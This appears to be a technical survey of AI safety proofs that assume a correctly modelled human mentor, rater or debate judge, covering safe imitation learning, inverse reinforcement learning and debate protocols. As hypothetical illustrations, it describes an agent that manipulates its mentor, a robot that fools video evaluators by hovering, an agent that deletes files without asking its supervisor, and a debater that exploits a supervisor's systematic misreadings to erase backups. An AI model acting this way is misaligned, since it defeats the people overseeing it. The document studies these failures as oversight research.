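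1. Replace Π with a finite set of policies that approximates all of its members.
2. Give each policy a weight and follow one drawn at random by weight. On a small random share of steps, query the mentor and cut the weights of the policies that predicted wrongly.
3. Before acting, look for an earlier query in which the mentor took the same action on a similar enough input. If there isn't one, query.

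Regret is then at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the largest loss one mistake can cause. The similarity check limits that loss, and realizability limits the number of mistakes. The weighting method makes only a few more mistakes than the best policy in the class, which makes almost none because the class contains the mentor's own policy.

With n input dimensions, the theorem gives

expected regret: of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

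expected queries: of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, σ measures how spread out the inputs are, and D is the greatest distance between two inputs. (When the theorem uses the Littlestone dimension, σ plays no part.) Both regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero, but very slowly when n is large. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues improves the query rate. For a million steps, keeping only the powers of T, the rates are:

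| Input dimensions | Share of steps queried, 2024 | Regret factor, 2024 | Share of steps queried, 2025 | Regret factor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |

Ten numbers are few for describing a patient or a road, but with ten dimensions, reducing the share of queries to 10% would take 10⁴² steps at the 2024 rate and 10²² at the 2025 rate. The table also makes the theorems' bounds look better than they are, because it leaves out a logarithmic factor. The logarithm of a million is about 14, and multiplying 0.52 by 14 gives a regret bound well above 1.

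For one input dimension, Plaut and colleagues have another algorithm that doesn't need to know the class. It divides the line into buckets, queries once in each, and splits any bucket it has used often. Suppose the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K stretches, with the same action throughout each stretch. For any number g the designer chooses, the algorithm makes at most (D + 4)g queries, and its regret is at most 2LKT/g². If T is a million, g is 31,623, D and L are 1, and K is 10, it queries on at most 16% of steps and its regret is at most 0.02. These bounds include all constants. The algorithm never uses K, so if the mentor's policy has 20 stretches instead, the regret bound only doubles. The guarantee is therefore much less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the human than one that requires exact membership in a known class, but it applies only in one dimension.

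### Local generalization is a second assumption about the human

The similarity check would be useless if the mentor's action on one input could be disastrous on a similar one. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming *local generalization*. For some number L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π*(x)) − μ(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where π* is the mentor's policy. In situation x, doing what the mentor would do in x′ has to be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.

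As Plaut and colleagues prove, local generalization holds if similar situations carry similar risks and the mentor always takes the safest action. If the mentor makes mistakes, it can fail even when similar situations carry similar risks. Suppose that deleting any file from a certain folder would be a catastrophe and keeping it would be perfectly safe. The mentor keeps the files under 10 megabytes and wrongly deletes the rest. The risks don't depend on size, and the mentor's policy belongs to the class of size limits, which has a VC dimension of 1. But for a file just under the limit, keeping it, as the mentor does, has a payoff of 1, while deleting it, as the mentor does with files just over the limit, has a payoff of 0. The two files can be as close in size as we like, so no L is large enough. Local generalization therefore fails purely because of how the mentor makes mistakes, even though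 realizability holds.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption with a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better encoding of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, only how far the current state is from certain earlier ones. They concede that measuring this distance perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. The problem is even harder with the file supervisor, because the encoding would have to separate files at exactly the size where the supervisor starts to go wrong, and someone would have to know about those mistakes in advance.

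Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, the payoff could be 1 for matching the mentor and 0 for anything else, so a single mismatch would be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove that in that case no algorithm that makes few queries can avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's class has a finite VC dimension.

### When the agent's actions change what happens next

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. A driver's actions, however, affect which situations come up later, and a good driver also has to reach a destination. The 2025 paper therefore uses Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state.

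Local generalization now has to cover state transitions. If the agent in state s takes the action the mentor would take in a nearby state s′, the probabilities of the possible next states must be close to those that follow from the mentor's action in s. Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues show that an agent's regret in the decision process is at most T + 1 times its regret in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. Their final result, Theorem 10, bounds both the regret and the number of queries by terms of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), leaving out logarithms and constants. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound on regret is about 0.53 per step, when the maximum reward is 1.

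This proof depends heavily on realizability. Standard methods that don't assume it have a regret of about √T in predicting the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues explain that such bounds are too weak for the proof's last step to produce average regret that goes to zero. They assume realizability because it reduces the number of mistakes to about d log T or less.

If their assumptions hold, Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to do about as well as the mentor, while Kosoy's agent can do far better because the mentor only has to take the best action occasionally. However, Kosoy's agent has to choose from a finite list of hypotheses about a finite world.

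### Whether such a mentor exists

These proofs can be criticized for assuming the hard part, a mentor who can avoid catastrophe. Kosoy conceded much of this in 2017, calling the requirement unrealistic for humans. The formalism can't model the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the mentor can avoid them all. The theorem allows for "corrupt" states, in which the mentor or the reward signal is no longer reliable, for instance because the agent has manipulated the mentor. But it requires that an uncorrupted mentor never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state.

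A critic later argued in an online discussion with Kosoy that, to know which actions are catastrophic, the mentor would have to understand much of the AI's plans and its picture of the world. If the AI is partway through building a nuclear reactor and the mentor doesn't understand reactors, there is no reason to expect the mentor to take a safe action when asked.

Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem. A person may act sanely when working alone and still be unable to take over from an AI halfway through a plan, because the reasoning behind the plan is hidden inside the AI. Kosoy proposed that the mentor keep a diary recording as much of their reasoning as possible, and that the agent, which learns from the mentor what is safe, be required to continue it. Since the mentor wouldn't build a reactor without having read an explanation of reactors, the agent wouldn't either. The critic answered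 that this amounts to requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed but argued that the transparency would come from the learning method itself, so engineers wouldn't have to add it by some other technique.

The diary is a reasonable answer to the worry about handing over control, but Kosoy offered it as an informal idea and hoped for a formal analysis. It also makes membership harder to satisfy, because the class must contain a correct account of how the mentor would respond to anything that might be written in the diary. The diary helps only if the mentor can tell a sound explanation from a persuasive but mistaken one.

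Kosoy has a stronger reply to the demand that the mentor know the environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and no observation can tell the two apart beforehand, no method can guarantee a good outcome. The most we can ask is that the agent do as well as the mentor's knowledge allows. Kosoy proves a version of this for a mentor who has only beliefs about the environment, showing that the agent approaches the best policy according to those beliefs. The proof requires the agent's prior to treat the mentor's beliefs as calibrated, so that things the mentor considers 90% likely happen 90% of the time. An overconfident mentor would break that condition, and the agent would have no reason to discount what the mentor believes.

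## Locating the assumption in methods that infer what a person wants

An imitator only has to predict what a person will do. A system meant to pursue the person's goals has to infer what they want from what they do, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) models the person as having a reward function R*, which a function g turns into the policy that the system observes. The designer doesn't know g and assumes a function f in its place. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). Realizability therefore requires R* to be among the candidate rewards and f to be the same as g.

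### The Boltzmann-rational model

The *Boltzmann-rational model* is one of the most common choices for f. It assumes that the person takes action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)), summing over all available actions b

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they settle on the best action. The person can make mistakes in this model, but the more reward a mistake loses, the less likely it is.

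For a single choice between two options, the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If β is 1 and A is worth 1 more than B, the person picks A 73% of the time. If A is worth 3 more, they pick it 95% of the time. Developers often use this formula to train language models on human ratings. They show raters pairs of answers, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a reward to the results.

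Economists use the same formula but explain the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option, and their choices look random only because the analyst can't see everything they see. The difference matters for an AI system that should correct people's mistakes but respect their reasons, because the system can't use the formula to distinguish a mistake from a choice made for a reason it can't see.

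### A perfect fit can give the wrong reward

If the reward can be anything, the Boltzmann-rational model can fit almost anyone's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a close relative, the maximum-entropy model, fits any policy that gives every action some probability. The designer can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For example, the file supervisor approves 5% of deletions without a backup. With a reward of ln 0.05 = −3.00 for approval and ln 0.95 = −0.05 for refusal, the model reproduces the supervisor exactly, even if those decisions came from a rulebook.

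So membership is nearly automatic here, and the weak point is the link between behaviour and wants.

Comparisons among three or more options can show that some people don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the logarithms of the odds add up. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model requires them to pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits their choices. But this test doesn't detect a consistent bias. If someone always gives longer answers extra credit, their log-odds still add up, because value plus extra credit is also a reward function.

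### Where the proofs use the model

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* in 2016. It treats a person and a robot as partners in a game with a shared reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot has a prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action. This update uses the behavioural model, which gives the probability of that action for each value of θ.

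In the ideal solution, the person plays their part in the best joint strategy, which may include deliberately teaching the robot. A designer can instead make the less demanding assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational. In both cases, a robot with the wrong model of the person's behaviour misreads every action, and its initial uncertainty about θ gives only temporary protection.

The *off-switch game*, by the same four researchers, analyzes when a robot will let a person turn it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the file agent gives a deletion a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the supervisor and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Deleting without asking is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the supervisor always knows which case it is and acts on it, asking is worth 0.6, because the supervisor blocks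 every bad deletion. An uncertain robot never does worse in expectation by deferring to a perfectly rational person who knows what they want.

If the supervisor is Boltzmann-rational, the result depends on β. When β is 1, the supervisor allows 73% of good deletions and 27% of bad ones, so asking is worth 0.33 and the agent asks. When β is 0.2, those figures are 55% and 45%, and asking is worth only 0.15, so the agent deletes the files without asking. An agent that wrongly believes β is 0.2 would therefore bypass a supervisor who could have helped. If the supervisor instead tends to make the wrong choice, allowing 27% of good deletions and 73% of bad ones, asking is worth −0.13, but an agent that assumes β is 1 still expects it to be worth 0.33.

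Theorems about learning from human comparisons typically assume that each rating is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward that belongs to the class. The system can then recover the difference between two rewards by inverting the formula:

r_A − r_B = (1/β) × ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

The result is correct only if the raters really choose by this formula.

### Whether a system can learn the behavioural model too

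Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the system can't learn f from the same behaviour. They call the behavioural model a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. Even if the system knows the person's policy π perfectly, every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains the behaviour equally well. Every reward belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward.

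The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and describe three absurd pairs that do very well by this measure:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
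- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π does, and the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, and a little extra code turns π into each of these three pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Similarly, reversing the sign of the reward in the true pair and making the planner seek the worst outcome leaves the predictions unchanged.

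Choosing the wrong one of these explanations could lead to very high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if nothing is known about the reward, whatever the agent does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

The argument has limits, because "not much more complex" leaves room for a simplicity prior to help. If the sign-reversed pair takes ten more bits to write down, its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller than that of the true pair. Observing behaviour can't change this ratio, but the ratio may be large enough already. The three absurd pairs are a bigger threat, because they can be written down without describing the person's values and biases separately. If that description takes many more bits than the policy alone, the absurd pairs have far more prior weight than the true pair. Armstrong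 and Mindermann give reasons to expect this. For example, a full account of someone's biases would have to include how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for wine, and how far for chocolate. But they present the claim as a conjecture, and it also depends on the choice of programming language.

The argument also covers only behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she had, if they understood what each step meant.

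Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. The Boltzmann-rational model is one such assumption. Preference inference may still work, but a designer who proposes to learn everything about the person from behaviour must have built in an assumption somewhere.

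### Which errors are harmless

Suppose a judge compares a short answer with a long one that is truly 0.3 worse. The designer assumes the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and collects very many ratings.

| Actual judge | How often the judge prefers the short answer | Inferred advantage of the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no bias | 57% | 0.30 |
| β = 2, no bias | 65% | 0.60 |
| β = 0.5, no bias | 54% | 0.15 |
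| β = 1, adds 0.5 for length | 45% | −0.20 |

Assuming the wrong noise level rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking, but the bias towards length reverses the ranking, and collecting more ratings does not correct this.

Skalse and Abate show how general this is. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one becomes the other through some combination of three changes:

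- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for any delay, on leaving
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average

The last two don't affect how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, and the first has the same effect as changing β. Their results imply that if the reward can be any function, a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann-rational model that always preserves the ranking of policies. With any other error, there is some reward for which the system gets the ranking wrong or encounters behaviour that is impossible under its model.

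A wrong β is harmless only if the true β is the same in every situation. Suppose a judge is careful about style (β = 2) and careless about safety (β = 0.5), but the designer assumes β = 1 for both. A change that gains 1 on style and loses 2 on safety has a true value of −1, but the system infers a gain of 2 on style and a loss of 1 on safety, so it approves the change.

This analysis counts every wrong ranking as a failure, however slight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two reward functions. They remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale both functions to the same size and take half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. They conclude that very mild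 misspecification can lead to very large errors.

This can happen when two options are nearly tied. Suppose someone picks the better option 50.1% of the time. If a slight bias reduces this to 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses and the distance jumps from 0 to 1. Yet with β at 1, the options differ in value by only 0.004, so choosing the worse one loses very little value. A large distance therefore shows that the system has the wrong goal, but we also need to know how much value would be lost by pursuing it.

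### How much damage a small error can do

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) assumes that the reward depends on one or more numerical parameters. It measures the error in the human model by KL divergence and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

Their negative result is for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset, any assumed model and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset. Yet the squared error in the system's estimate of this person's reward is more than half the largest possible.

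In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and so does the reward parameter. People with a low parameter should prefer low actions. The dataset contains a single action, 1, so the system infers a parameter close to 1. The person's parameter is actually close to 0, but they hugely overvalue a tiny range of actions next to 1. This range can be arbitrarily narrow, which keeps the KL divergence small. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and I expect most readers to agree, because the proof constructs the person after the data are known and puts the quirk exactly where the data are.

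Their positive result bounds the damage:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

It needs two conditions. First, the data would identify the true reward if the human model were right. Second, the person and the model both satisfy *strong log-concavity*, meaning the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, by at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Sensible behaviour can break this second condition. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

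The length-biased judge satisfies both conditions if the true difference between the answers can't exceed 1 in either direction, which makes c 0.149. The judge's KL divergence from the unbiased model is 0.031, so the theorem allows a reward error of up to 0.65. The actual error of 0.5 is within that bound but exceeds the 0.3 difference between the answers, so the ranking is still reversed. The bound would rule out a reversal only if the KL divergence were below 0.007. If differences of up to 5 were possible, c would fall to 0.004, and the same KL divergence would allow a reward error of up to 3.9.

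Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for particular biases, such as caring too little about the future. Suppose a reward loses 2% of its value with each step of delay in the model, but 10% for the person. With five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound is 1,200, which is far too large to be useful.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error shrank as the assumed model came closer to the simulated person. They then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these people and blended it, in increasing proportions, into a near-optimal model. The system's estimate of where the person wanted to land improved steadily. But the system had only one number to infer, and each step added more of the policy that imitated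 people. The result therefore doesn't assure a designer who corrects one bias and overlooks another that the estimate will improve.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared systems that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with systems that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption worsened inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this choice is evidence that the distant reward isn't much better.

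An imperfect model can still be useful when the aim is modest. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Learning the bias or modelling beliefs

One reply is to measure the bias and subtract it. The designer could show the length-biased judge pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length. The judge would pick the longer one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.5, and removing the bonus would restore the correct ranking. But someone has to certify that the answers are equally good, which is a normative assumption. The bonus must also be the same for the answers the designer wants to rank. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues, who tried in 2019 to learn biases from behaviour across similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge.

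Another reply is to model what the person believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes hovered in front of the ball instead, and evaluators watching on video thought it had succeeded. A system that treats their approval as approval of hovering learns to hover. If it correctly modeled the evaluators' belief that they had seen a grasp, it could credit the approval to grasping.

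In Lang and Forré's theory, behaviour has features, such as "the ball is grasped", and the person values each one:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × value to the person)

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × value to the person)

The system is given the strengths and the feedback, and solves for the values. This can leave some ambiguity. If the evaluators always believe that a grasp is firm, the system can infer only the combined value of "grasped" and "firm" from their feedback, not how much they would value a loose grasp. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no such ambiguity affects the value of any possible behaviour.

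This method requires the designer to know everything about the person's evaluation except their values. The designer must know which features the person thinks in terms of, when each is really present, and what the person believes after each observation. Lang and Forré accept that this is unrealistic. They show that a complete model is still enough if it *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows. Coverage is a weaker form of realizability. Adding features makes coverage easier to achieve but can make completeness harder, because the same feedback then has to determine more values. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

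### People who are still learning

All these methods treat the person's policy as fixed, but someone new to a film service may still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of learner.

If the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that their average regret shrinks towards zero, the system can do well by assuming that their latest choice is their favourite. If a viewer's total regret over 10,000 films is 100, the system's total is at most 101, which averages about 1% of the maximum reward per film. But no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer values the alternatives. If someone settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, their choices don't show whether comedies were a close second.

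The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann-rational formula, using estimates of the rewards that improve over time. This person still picks comedies occasionally, and the system can infer how much they value comedies from how often they do so. With enough data, it can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, just by counting choices. The system learns more from the noisier person, but only because it knows the formula for the noise, including β. Both results also assume that the person eventually learns what is good for them, so they don't cover a viewer who would like documentaries best but never discovers this.

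### Settling for a nearby reward or a set of rewards

A designer might accept a reward that is only close to the person's own. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have a system choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. Their main theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known level of randomness. If the expert falls short of this, the results still hold, with an added error proportional to the shortfall.

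This result sounds much more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's conclusion, partly because it measures something different. Villin and colleagues evaluate a policy that is as random as the expert's, and their measure of performance includes a bonus for randomness. The guarantee doesn't extend to a system that optimises the reward harder than the person did. In the length example, a policy as random as the judge's would choose the long answer 55% of the time, as the judge does, and lose only 0.031. A system that always chose the answer with the highest inferred reward would choose the long one every time and lose 0.3.

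Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a behavioural model. Instead, someone declares an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible policy, and the system keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits. They prove that this set can narrow towards the right rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and Bradley–Terry methods keep a constant error while their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

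Suppose the length-biased judge's declared limit is 0.2 per choice. The long answer could be anywhere from 0.36 worse to 0.44 better than the short one. This range includes the true value, 0.3 worse, but doesn't settle which answer is better. If we add a second judge who has a declared limit of 0.05 and picks the short answer 90% of the time, the long answer can be at most 0.06 better. A cautious system would then choose the short answer, risking a loss of 0.06 instead of 0.36.

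The method assumes that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. The length-biased judge loses 0.165 per choice. A declared limit of 0.1 would have given a range from 0.18 worse to 0.22 better, which excludes the true value. The designer still has to know how large a loss the judge's mistakes cause, though no longer how the judge makes them.

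## Locating the assumption in proofs where a person judges a debate

A person's ratings are of little use for training a system whose work is too long or technical for that person to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. The hope is that one debater will point out a mistake the judge would not have found alone. Proofs about debate replace the judge with a human oracle, so they assume real people answer as the oracle does.

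### Checking one step of a long computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a task as a step-by-step procedure, M, that sometimes puts a yes-or-no question to the human. Running M in full would settle the matter but would take far too many human judgements. In the simplest version, the human always gives the same answer to the same question, and the debate has three steps:

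1. The first debater, Alice, writes out every step of M, including the answers the human would supposedly give, and reaches a conclusion.
2. The second debater, Bob, names one step as wrong.
3. A simple program, the verifier, checks only that step. If the step is a question for the human, the verifier asks it.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it, and Bob can find that step by running M. If Alice has followed M correctly, any accusation Bob makes fails. The human therefore answers at most one question, however many steps M takes. An honest debater needs only about as much computing power as M, even against an opponent with unlimited power.

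*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the verifier has to read. For a computation made of a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the gate that Bob disputes, and three for its output and two inputs. Reading so few bits saves the judge a lot of time, but it also means one wrong reading can decide the debate.

### When the human answers at random

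The main theorem of doubly-efficient debate allows a person's answers to vary, but assumes that each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes. M, the computation that consults these answers, must output yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no.

At each step, Alice now states the probability of the next outcome, and the debaters pick the outcome using a random number that neither of them controls. Bob can stop the debate at any step. If he does, the verifier asks the human the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the probability Alice stated. If the right answer to the whole debate is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning at 2/5 or less. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

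Small errors in many steps could add up, so the theorem also requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*:

change in the probability that M says yes < K × largest change in the human's probability of saying yes to any question

Suppose M outputs yes only if the human approves all of a million items, and the human is certain to approve each one. If the probability of approving each item fell to 0.999999, M's chance of outputting yes would fall from 100% to 37%, so K has to be above 630,000. If M instead checked the human's approval of one item chosen at random, K would be about 1.

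The number of human answers needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of M. With the paper's constants and K = 1, the verifier rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more. Measuring the share that precisely takes about 20 million answers to the same question.

The theorem therefore assumes three things about the person:

- The probability of a yes depends only on the question, and not on how tired the person is or what they have just read.
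- Each answer is independent of all the others, even when the question is the same.
- Honest debaters can predict the person very accurately. When K is 1, the proof needs Alice's figures to be within 1/1,200 of the true probabilities.

The last of these is approximate realizability again, now applied to the debaters' own model of the human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overstate the power of AI systems.

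### The human's answers define what is correct

This theorem defines the right answer as the one that M would reach by consulting the human. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the same observation about formal analyses of debate in general.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and M requires leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out, stating that 3/4 of people would call it flawed. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if close to 3/4 of them see a flaw, and the result doesn't depend on whether the study is actually flawed.

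Suppose the file agent tries to erase a company's backups, which it may do if any document in an archive of a million authorises it. M queries the supervisor about each document and outputs yes if the supervisor says yes to any of them. No document authorises the erasure, but the supervisor misreads 0.1% of them as authorising it, always the same 1,000, and nobody knows which. Alice needs to name only one of these. Bob disputes it, the verifier asks the supervisor, who accepts it, and the agent erases the backups.

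The theorem still holds, because M would have reached the same conclusion if the supervisor had read the whole archive. An audit of 100 randomly chosen documents would probably not reveal the problem either, since it has a 90% chance of including none of the 1,000.

Random errors would be less serious than systematic ones, which repeated questions can't correct. If the supervisor had an independent 0.1% chance of misreading a document each time, M could ask about each document five times and take the majority answer. This would reduce the expected number of misjudged documents from 1,000 to 0.01.

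### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests assuming that the human, H, doesn't make too many errors, though we don't know where they are:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, when x is drawn from a distribution of questions μ

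Bob, whose job is to refute Alice, then chooses a rule that marks certain questions, and he may replace the human's answers to those questions with any others. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

Suppose ε is 0.1% and μ gives every document in the archive equal weight. Bob may replace up to 1,000 answers, which is enough to correct all the misreadings, so the backups are safe. But if the supervisor reads everything correctly and exactly one document authorises the erasure, Bob can replace that answer too, and Alice loses even though she is right. To win, Alice needs the supervisor to say yes to at least 1,001 documents, because at least one of those answers must then be correct.

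A rule covering every possible question would be too large to write down. Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. For each question, Cliff outputs whether to reject the human's answer and is then reset, so that earlier questions can't influence later ones. The verifier also runs Cliff on random questions from μ to check that the rejections stay within ε. Irving notes that Cliff might have to compute a great deal in advance, and is unsure how to avoid this.

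### What the computation has to tolerate

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give a precise version of the property that Irving's protocol needs. A computation is *ε-robust* if changing any of the oracle's answers, up to a fraction ε of them, leaves its output the same. They consider this a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, since a result that depends on a few fallible judgements doesn't mean much.

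The archive search isn't robust, because changing one answer in a million can reverse the result. A vote can be robust when the margin is large enough. If M asks whether most of the documents support some claim, and the supervisor says that 60% do, nearly 100,000 answers would have to change to reverse the result.

Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by asking each question in several phrasings, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't work for the archive search, because with five versions of each question, changing three answers out of five million would reverse the result. That is a smaller fraction than the one in a million needed without rephrasing. Rephrasing helps if the errors are independent, as in the calculation above, but the definition allows the errors to be anywhere.

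When a computation is robust, the proof no longer needs an honest debater. A single AI system lists the answers it says the human would give. If its conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong, so checking enough of them at random will probably find an error. In the vote, with ε close to 10%, 44 checks have a 99% chance of catching a false conclusion. Most of the proof is about preventing the AI from changing its list midway. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this more efficiently by restoring the AI to a saved state between questions. In the paper's test, which used an image classifier as the oracle instead of a person, the verifier typically needed about 76 answers from the oracle, even for a computation containing 67 million questions.

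These checks compare the AI's list with what the human would say, so they can't detect the human's own mistakes. Robustness makes up for those mistakes only if they affect at most a fraction ε of the questions that actually come up in the computation.

### Which questions, and how many errors

Irving points out that μ could be either the distribution of questions that people normally face or the distribution that reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Someone who is wrong about 0.1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about every question in a debate if skilled debaters steer towards that 0.1%. The second distribution is the better one to use because we can observe it in the behaviour of trained debaters. But each further round of training may change it, which would make earlier measurements of the error rate out of date.

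Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions we would want a judge to answer have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving offered two replies. In some cases, a larger or more expert team with more time can give more accurate answers than the judge, and if we know μ, we can learn something about ε by comparing the two. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

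The first reply is useful but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the comparison can't reveal errors that the expert team shares with the judge. The second gives the largest ε that developers have the resources for, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate. In that case the guarantee doesn't apply, and developers wouldn't learn this from the tuning process.

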